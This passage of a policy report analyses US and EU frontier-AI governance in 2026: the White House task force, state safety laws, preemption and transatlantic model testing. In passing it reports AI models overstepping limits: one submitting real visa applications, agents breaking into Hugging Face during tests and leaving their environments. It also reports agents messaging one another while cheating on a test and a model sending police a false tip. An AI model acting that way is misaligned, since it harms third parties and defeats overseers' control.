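Trump announced the Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Michael, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The vice president and the defence and Treasury secretaries are also members, according to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (Semafor, 2026). None of the four leaders runs the Commerce Department, whose testing centre has evaluated frontier models for longer than any other part of the government.

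The Force has 120 days to report to Trump on AI's risks and opportunities. Its subjects include cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that the Force would assess the risks while preventing overregulation that stifles innovation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). Given that brief, the Force is unlikely to recommend strict rules, though it could.

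The 120 days began on 15 October, when the Force held its first official meeting and adopted its charter (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The report is therefore due around 12 February 2027. At the same meeting, the Force commissioned a study from the president's science advisers covering "model control and accountability", cyberattacks and biological threats. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, took charge of a working group on the Accord. The Force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

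### The demand for incident reports

The Force had made its first demand of developers a few days before that meeting. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's website, one in May and 19 in August. Anthropic had asked the model to fill in a practice copy of the form, but the copy failed to load, and the model found and submitted the real form instead, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The department processed none of the applications.

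The next day the Force's leaders said in a statement that developers "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," they wrote (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). Semafor's Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the directive a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

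The statement has little legal basis, since it cites no law and sets no penalty. It mentions a memorandum of understanding with the developers, presumably the Accord, but under the Accord's four commitments the reports go to a company's own board, not to the government. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the Force's charter proposes examining whether developers should have a legal duty to report breaches, hacks and attempts to bypass safeguards. This suggests that no such duty exists yet.

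Michael is designing the system through which companies will report. On 16 October, the day after the Force's first meeting, three agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing, which define a "control incident". Under these practices, companies should keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what their agents did, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting. The agencies also set up channels for reporting near-misses, events that did no harm but created a foreseeable risk of an incident. Hoefer argues that near-misses are useful because a collection of them can reveal what repeatedly comes close to failing, rather than just what failed once in an accident.

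Hoefer also warns that more candid reports are more useful to plaintiffs, regulators and prosecutors who want to know what a company knew and when. The choice of officials makes this problem worse. Ferguson's agency had begun an inquiry into the summer's test escapes, and Michael's department had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and was still fighting the company in court. Michael said he expected to treat Anthropic like any other developer on the task force, but Anthropic's lawyers would still have good reason to review every report carefully before sending it to him. The EU's AI Office has a similar conflict because it receives reports from companies it can fine, although the Code of Practice provides that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

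### The list of existing laws

On 4 November Michael told a technology conference in Napa, California, that the Force would set out all the laws and regulations that apply to American AI developers "in the next week or two". He said the aim was to give Americans confidence that the companies would do the right thing. Otherwise, he warned, the "535 legislators" in Congress would write rules that "could kill the industry", according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*.

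His two weeks ended on 18 November. Reuters did not mention any such list in its report, carried by CNA, on the Force's 3 December meeting with the companies.

Michael expected the list to show that existing laws were "more than sufficient" for AI developers, as he had said in the autumn interview, based on his own reading and what Ferguson had told him. Even if he is wrong, a list would help companies and victims see which agency is responsible for what. But laws against fraud, defective products and computer crime, which apply to AI companies as they do to everyone else, set no safety rules for frontier models. The June export order and the July test escapes had exposed this gap.

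### The December deadlines

The Accord contained no dates, but the companies agreed to some on 3 December, when they met the Force's three vice chairs and Kratsios (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "will aim to" hold a meeting of its independent board committee to review compliance.

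These dates are useful because outsiders can check whether companies meet some of them. For example, journalists can ask a company to name the auditor it has in place on 1 January. The steps are probably modest for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, since all three already run safety teams and must give the EU a written safety framework under the Code.

The order of the steps is awkward, though, because the auditors arrive a month before the companies must have any minimum standards, and at first may have little to measure the controls against. The boards are supposed to review compliance on or before the day the standards fall due. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so the first board reviews will probably rely on what each company's own staff tell the directors.

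### The Accord and the Code of Practice

Signing is voluntary for both the White House accord and the EU's Code. But the EU adopted the AI Act before it published the Code, and a company that rejects the Code must still comply with the Act.

| | White House Accord | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Risks it names | Cyber, biological and chemical threats; unintended hacking by models | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
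| Who checks | The company's own team, an auditor it hires and a committee of its board | The company, usually with outside evaluators; the AI Office reads the results and can test the model itself |
| What the company publishes | A timetable for its controls, under the December agreement | At most summaries; full reports go to the AI Office |
| Incident reports | None in the text; the Force demands "immediate" disclosure | First report to the AI Office within 2 to 15 days |
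| What happens on breach | No penalty | No penalty under the Code itself; under the Act, a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and possible withdrawal from the EU market |
| Who can change the terms | The signatories, with no set procedure | The AI Office can organise a revision of the Code; changing the Act takes a Commission proposal and the consent of Parliament and Council |
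| What remains if a company leaves | No federal safety duties | All the Act's duties |

The Accord is stricter than the Code on outside checks. Every signatory must use an independent auditor or evaluator, while under the Code a company can instead explain why it did not use one. The Accord also covers training more clearly than the Code, whose ambiguity may make it difficult for the Commission to penalise OpenAI or Anthropic for what their models did in tests.

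Both documents largely let each company decide how much risk is acceptable. But the AI Office can question that judgment and demand evidence, and it can open an evaluation if the answers are poor. The Accord gives no American official a comparable right. If an auditor finds a serious fault and the board does nothing, the government may never learn of it.

### Whether companies can police themselves

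Trump praised the executives for "tremendous self-policing", while European coverage criticized the accord for the same thing. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) contrasted the pledge, which has no legal force, with the fines that the same companies face in Europe. This contrast is accurate about the law, although the Commission had not yet fined anyone under the AI Act's rules for models.

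Democrats in Congress objected mostly to the lack of a statute. Representative Lori Trahan told CNN that the Force lacked a durable strategy backed by congressional authorisation. Representative Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce concrete protections or serve as a public-relations exercise. Senator Mark Warner had already proposed a mandatory review by the National Security Agency, with penalties, as an alternative.

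One advantage of self-regulation is speed. The companies' first deadlines come three months after the signing, while the European Commission could not fine a model developer until more than five years after it proposed the AI Act. Engineers at OpenAI or Google also understand their systems better than any official, and they can change a control within days when a new danger appears. Detailed rules written in 2024 would probably not have covered agents that leave one another messages while cheating on a test.

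The summer's incidents weaken the argument from expertise. OpenAI missed the Hugging Face intrusion for days despite knowing its own models. Anthropic did not discover until late September that one of its models had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Both companies had plenty of skilled staff and strong reasons to catch these failures. An outside auditor might have asked why nobody was watching, which is a good argument for the Accord's third commitment and for having the auditor report to someone other than the company.

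Voluntary commitments can also become law. In July 2023, seven American companies made voluntary safety commitments to Joe Biden's White House, including outside testing before release, and Biden issued an executive order on AI three months later. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. The Accord leaves the same route open with a sentence about codifying its commitments, but Michael presents the Force's work as a way to keep Congress from legislating.

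Clayton expects AI governance to develop through dialogue, and he has pointed to the risk-management models of the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which he used to chair. The Accord closely resembles the system for checking the accounts of companies listed on American stock exchanges, in which managers run internal controls, an outside firm audits them and an independent board committee oversees the process. But Congress made that system law in 2002, after the fraud at the energy company Enron, whose accounts an outside auditor had approved. The law also created a body to inspect the auditors and made it a crime for executives to certify accounts they know to be false, and the AI companies have adopted the structure without either measure.

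Clayton's report to Trump is due less than two weeks after the target date for the first board reviews. He will probably have to advise the president on whether the companies' controls are good enough before any auditor has finished checking them.

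## Congress, the states and the fight over federal override

The AI developers that signed the White House Accord already had binding safety duties in California. The state's frontier-model law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois follow on 1 January 2027. These state laws are closer to the EU's rules than any federal law is. Donald Trump's administration has spent a year trying to override state AI laws, but a president cannot do that alone, and Congress has so far refused to help.

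### What California and New York require

SB 53 covers general models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Joe Biden's revoked order. It applies its heaviest duties to "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model poses a catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The law counts only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision,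 or escapes human control.

The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model. It normally reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months on the risks of using its models internally, and it may not punish safety staff who report serious dangers. Only the attorney general can seek the law's civil penalties, and only from large developers, but safety staff who face retaliation can sue.

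New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, on condition that lawmakers bring it closer to California's law. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). The changes cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). New York kept a much shorter reporting deadline than California's. Large developers must also register their owners with the state and help pay for the office that supervises them.

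| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations, as a presumption |
| First report on a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
| Report if someone steals the model's weights and nobody is hurt | Not required | Not required | 5 days |
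| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Both states also require a developer to alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

A company can reuse much of its EU paperwork in California and New York, because all three systems require a written framework, risk assessments and incident reports. But a report to Brussels does not count as a report to either state. The states accept a substitute only for incident reports, and only under a federal rule that the state has designated as at least roughly equivalent to its own. Davis Polk noted that no federal reporting standard existed. After a serious incident, a developer might therefore have to report separately to the AI Office and to each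 state.

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to pay an independent firm to check their compliance every year, a requirement that neither California nor New York has, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The White House Accord also includes a promise of outside auditors, but the Illinois attorney general can seek up to $3 million from a company that repeatedly breaks the state's law.

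### California's suit against OpenAI

The July breach of Hugging Face exposed a gap in SB 53. A "critical safety incident" generally requires death, injury or catastrophic damage, and the breach caused none of these. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that its agents' conduct did not meet that test.

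SB 53 is clearer than the AI Act about unreleased models. A developer's framework must cover the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. A company that violates its own framework can face a penalty even if it had no incident to report.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November over the Hugging Face hack. The claims he has described publicly rest on older, general laws and allege unfair business practices and a public nuisance. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026), his office called the breach "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. Bonta said the breach was one of 80 known incidents. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports OpenAI's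 reply that the suit singled it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified.

Bonta wants $2,500 per violation and a court order requiring OpenAI to monitor its tests and secure the environments where it runs them, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The order would matter far more, since it would let a judge supervise how a frontier developer tests its models. When Bonta filed the suit, the European Commission was still gathering answers from OpenAI about the same breach.

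### A year of attempts to override state law

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal statute preempts, or overrides, state laws that conflict with it. Congress can write the preemption into the statute, or a court can infer it from the statute. An executive order cannot preempt state law unless a statute gives the president that power.

In 2025 Congress rejected two attempts to override state AI laws. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on those laws from a budget bill. A second attempt, in the annual defence bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

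Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). It also put states with "onerous" AI laws at risk of losing some funding from a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected. The Commerce Department was supposed to identify the offending laws within 90 days, but its review had stalled by May, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

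The Justice Department's best-known case was in Colorado, where Elon Musk's xAI had sued over a 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination. The department intervened on xAI's side, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The law was closer to the EU's postponed high-risk rules than to SB 53. On 14 May, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a milder replacement that relies mostly on giving people notice. The privacy group EPIC complained that it dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuit may have contributed to the change, but it set no precedent that other states must follow.

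In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. That theory is weak against SB 53 because there are no federal safety rules for frontier models that it could conflict with. The Justice Department could instead argue that a state law unconstitutionally burdens trade between states. That argument does not require an act of Congress, but the department has not yet won a ruling on it.

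The White House also asked Congress for a statute. Its four-page National Policy Framework of 20 March 2026 recommended that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). Under the framework, states could still enforce general laws against fraud and laws that protect children, decide where companies build data centres, and set rules for their own use of AI. House Republican leaders endorsed the framework and considered attaching an override to popular bills on children's online safety, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*. By the end of November, Congress had not passed an override.

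### One national rule or many

David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, argued in March that "50 different state regulatory regimes" would stifle innovation and endanger America's lead. The number of bills partly supports his argument. Legislators in 46 states had introduced more than 1,800 AI bills by July 2026, according to lawyers interviewed by Slaughter and May. A small company selling one product nationwide could spend a lot on lawyers just to learn which laws apply to it.

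The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, estimates that federal preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the group's assumption that state laws greatly slow adoption.

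The complaint that state rules conflict is much weaker for frontier models. California and New York use the same computation and revenue thresholds, and Illinois modelled its law on California's. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three laws "essentially a national framework". A developer that meets New York's 72-hour reporting deadline also meets California's.

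There are better arguments for a federal law. The National Security Agency can test a model's hacking ability, which a state emergency office probably cannot do. California's legislature also sets rules that affect people in Ohio, who cannot vote for its members. But both arguments support replacing state laws with a strong federal safety law, and so far Congress has had no such law to put in their place.

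More than 200 state legislators made a similar case in a June letter asking Congress to drop preemption from a draft federal bill. They warned that a freeze would limit their ability to respond as AI advanced quickly. The signatories were 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). The nearly even party split is good evidence that the dispute is as much about who should regulate AI as about how strict the rules should be.

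### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

They opposed the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published on 4 June. It would have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, while leaving them free to regulate how people use AI. In return, large developers would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months and would have faced fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. The draft would also have given CAISI, the government's testing centre, $300 million over three years, about ten times its present budget, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

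Labour unions and consumer groups rejected the proposal within hours. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but "net-negative as written" because it would override so much state law.

The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills and introduced the safety rules as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The bill's duties grow with a company's size, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to let a licensed outside body continuously assess their safeguards.

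That assessor would ask whether a company's safeguards ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The EU's Code of Practice lacks a common legal standard like this, but the standard is loose because a company could defend a very dangerous model by predicting very large benefits.

The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. Federal officials could restrict a frontier model on those grounds only through this process. Anthropic had none of these protections when Commerce restricted its models in June. But Commerce cited foreign military intelligence in that case, so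 a future secretary might still use export controls to avoid the new limits.

The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead, under which federal law would override only weaker state rules. If Congress set a 15-day reporting deadline, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline. Companies would then still have to follow the strictest state's rules, which is roughly what they wanted a federal law to prevent. Obernolte has not agreed to the change, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

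### Divisions within both parties

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the strictest bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine Reason objected that it would criminalise AI systems that already exist. The main question is how broadly officials would interpret the precursor traits, because a ban aimed at hypothetical systems could also cover products that millions of people use.

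In November Casar called a narrower ban on AI self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Trahan's revised bill would require disclosure and audits of the same practice. Democrats therefore broadly agree that self-improvement needs oversight but disagree on whether to stop it. Some Democrats want quicker, less ambitious action. Sam Liccardo, whose California district covers much of Silicon Valley, said in September that Congress needed "to get Jay's legislation done", meaning Obernolte's (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

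Republicans are also divided. Obernolte wants binding rules for frontier developers in exchange for a national standard, while Trump's officials have mostly treated such rules as a threat to industry. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee senator who helped defeat the 2025 freeze, drafted a bill in March that would override state laws only where they conflict with it. The bill's audits would look for political bias in high-risk AI systems, which has little to do with frontier risk.

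Josh Hawley, who led the Senate inquiry into the July breach, belongs to the Republican Party's populist wing, which worries about mass unemployment as well as safety. He wants Congress to make developers liable for the damage their AI causes. Journal du Net's *La régulation de l'IA progresse outre-Atlantique, malgré la bienveillance de Donald Trump* suggested before the elections that the populists might join a Democratic majority to pass AI rules.

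Other bills already have supporters in both parties. Nathaniel Moran, the Republican sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, now co-chairs a House caucus on AI safety and innovation with two Democrats. State attorneys general from both parties also urged Congress in September to regulate large AI models, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

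### The midterms and the veto

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November and will take control in January. They flipped seven Senate seats, including Texas and South Carolina, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). By 1 December they had at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and a 56–44 majority in the Senate. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. The question combined the two subjects, so the result does not show how many of those voters were thinking about frontier risk.

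Trump said before the vote that he would "become Mr. Veto" if he lost Congress, and that they would probably make deals later. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Passing an ordinary bill in the Senate usually takes 60 votes, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans there. Hawley and Blackburn could provide some of those votes, but a safety law that Trump opposes would need much wider Republican support.

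The new majority has other means of influence. Without Trump's signature, Democratic committee chairs can subpoena AI companies' records on the summer's incidents, and the Senate can refuse to confirm his nominees. Democrats could also try to add money for CAISI or reporting duties for developers to the annual spending bills, which Trump needs Congress to pass. He could veto a spending bill, but he would risk a government shutdown.

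Democratic leaders have not settled who will run the AI agenda. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker of the House, declined in October to rule out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against one to protect their own authority.

Democrats can block a federal override by not passing one, and Trump cannot use his veto to force one through. His Justice Department can still sue states, but it will probably have more laws to challenge. Democrats gained six governorships in November, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments.

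## Joint testing, summits and pacts across the Atlantic

American and European officials still work together on how to test frontier models, through a network of government institutes that both belong to. They have found it much harder to get access to the same models, share results and agree on which accidents to report. A series of summits and appeals between June and November 2026 aimed at closer cooperation, but the White House opposed any common authority. By the end of the year Britain was planning a pact of its own, and Washington was discussing AI risk with Beijing without Europe.

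### The network of testing institutes

Ten members formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* names CAISI as the founder, although the centre was then the US AI Safety Institute under Biden.

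In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain the coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The United States had dropped "safety" from its own institute's name six months earlier, so the new name probably made it easier for the Americans to stay.

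In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and finished its first guide to good practice, meant for outside evaluators. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises it. The guide covers how to choose a test that fits the question, make results comparable, and draw out what a model can do before concluding that it lacks an ability. It builds on an earlier American document from NIST, CAISI's parent body.

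Officials in Brussels and Washington could disagree about how dangerous a model is only because their tests allowed it different numbers of attempts. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of breaking into a test system on each attempt. An institute that allows one attempt will usually record a failure, while an institute that allows ten independent attempts will see at least one success about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8^10).

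Shared methods could also help the AI Office judge the reports that companies send it. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that developers make important decisions about what "safe" means and when to stop testing, but don't have to disclose them as decisions. It proposes a public list of these choices so that regulators can compare companies without dictating what they choose. The Code of Practice already requires signatories to explain why they consider a risk acceptable, but an official who reads only one company's explanation has little to compare it with.

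The network mostly shares methods rather than findings. Canada's institute recommended that evaluators publish their aims and methods but withhold sensitive material, such as test questions about biological weapons and techniques for bypassing safeguards. Publishing that material would help attackers, but withholding it means governments can exchange the most important results only in private, which requires more trust than agreeing on a manual.

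CAISI is an awkward partner for such exchanges because it must resist foreign regulation of American technology (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*), and its EU colleagues work for one such regulator. It does have expertise. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, and that developers often gave it versions with reduced safeguards.

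The White House has also tightened its control over CAISI. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported in October that three senior CAISI officials would move there and answer to Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross. Any new arrangement between CAISI and the AI Office would therefore probably need Kratsios's approval, and he has rejected global governance of AI more often than any other official.

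### Who sees a model before release

When Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April, Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested it. The institute found a significant advance in hacking ability but could not say whether the model could defeat well-defended systems. Politico asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about Mythos, and only Germany's confirmed that it had opened talks with Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The German agency had not been able to test the model.

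In May OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no such offer, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The latter company was not entirely free to grant access. TechRadar's *EU to talk with Anthropic over access to Mythos AI Model* reports that White House officials had just rejected Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to several dozen more organisations.

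In late May, Anthropic proposed giving ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos. The two sides argued for months about what ENISA could do with the model, interrupted by the June export order. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get.

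The AI Office's new power to demand access may not help with a model like that. Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations, and the AI Act mostly applies to models on the EU market. Developers are most likely to hold back their most dangerous models, so European regulators may have the weakest claim to see them. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories, which would avoid this problem, but a laboratory in California would have to agree to let them in.

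Britain had better access to models than the EU, though it had less AI law. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the British institute cannot compel a company to share a model and relies on goodwill. They credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in tests before release. The arrangement faltered in September, after the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give Britain their newest models until the US government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, which cites Politico.

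A senior American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems first, "because they're American companies". This has some logic, since a model that finds flaws in widely used software endangers anyone who has not yet repaired them. But British hospitals and banks run much of the same software, so delaying British testers delays them too. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

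The effect was uneven. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that it had not received Mythos 5.1 but had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not list them all, so it is unclear whether they included Mythos 5.1.

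Narayan acknowledged that this might not last. "When you're reliant on someone else's technology", he said, "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). The American companies were not legally required to follow the White House's request, and the White House could legally make it again.

Britain has been building other partnerships. In April Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). On 13 October Britain renewed an agreement with Canada to share information on frontier risks and explore joint evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Sensitive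 reports will go through the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026), which reprints the statement. No EU country belongs to the Five Eyes, so Britain could probably share little of that material with Brussels.

### Why results do not cross the Atlantic

American secrecy is one reason. European officials can't see the National Security Agency's classified benchmark, and developers may have to redact classified results from the reports they send to Brussels. CAISI's unclassified evaluations would be easier to share, but the centre has stopped publishing its research.

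EU law restricts sharing in the other direction. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission to protect the trade secrets and source code it receives. The Commission may pass confidential information to regulators outside the EU only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. CAISI tests models by agreement and does not regulate companies, so lawyers might dispute whether it counts as a regulator. The restriction is useful because companies would send less detailed reports if they expected a foreign government to read them.

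American officials could reasonably ask how well the European Commission would guard a dangerous model. When Politico asked in May what safeguards the Commission was preparing, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said only that it would take the necessary precautions.

The two sides also classify accidents differently. The table applies the Code's deadlines and the American agencies' October guidance to three invented events.

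| Event | EU Code of Practice | US federal guidance |
|---|---|---|
| During a test, an agent breaks into a company's servers and nobody told it to | Serious cybersecurity breach; first report within 5 days, if the AI Act covers tests | Control incident; voluntary practices apply |
| An outsider's planted commands make an agent cause lasting damage to a power grid | Disruption of critical infrastructure; first report within 2 days | Not a control incident, because the agencies treat planted commands as instructions |
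| An agent leaves its test environment, but staff stop it before it reaches anyone | No deadline | Near-miss; voluntary report |

The Code sorts incidents mainly by the harm they cause, while the American guidance sorts them by whether someone instructed the model. Both approaches are reasonable, since a minister responsible for power stations wants to know about the damage and an engineer wants to know why the model caused it. But officials who wanted to combine the two sets of records would have to reclassify many cases by hand. The Super Intelligence Force adds to the problem because it demands that developers disclose "incidents" immediately but does not define the word.

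The categories could be brought closer without a treaty. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that New York and California have coordinated their definitions. They also mention a taxonomy of AI incidents from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that includes the United States and most EU members.

### Évian, Washington and Geneva

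G7 leaders met at Évian in France from 15 to 17 June, three days after the Commerce Department cut off Anthropic's European users. Von der Leyen, who attends for the EU, proposed a US-European alliance on AI. France had invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral to a working lunch with the leaders.

The results that Tanner and colleagues describe do not include the alliance. The leaders adopted nine declarations, and most of the commitments on AI concerned children, including one to adapt a chatbot's language to the user's age. The leaders also discussed sharing information about incidents, but their texts did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's voluntary scheme under which developers report how they manage risks, although the G7 had updated it only a month before.

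The EU did join an American-led group that month: Pax Silica, a State Department initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI infrastructure and critical minerals. Ten new partners, including the EU, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands, joined at its summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June. Participants at a meeting of experts in July said that, after the Fable shutdown, many members wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models. Membership does not give them that reassurance, and the group has no programme for testing models.

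The UN held the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to all 193 member states, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The General Assembly had approved the dialogue by consensus in August 2025. A month later, at a Security Council debate, the United States was the only country to push back against it, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

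The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office, to the Geneva session, where she spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. Roberto Viola, the Commission's top official for digital policy, called for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

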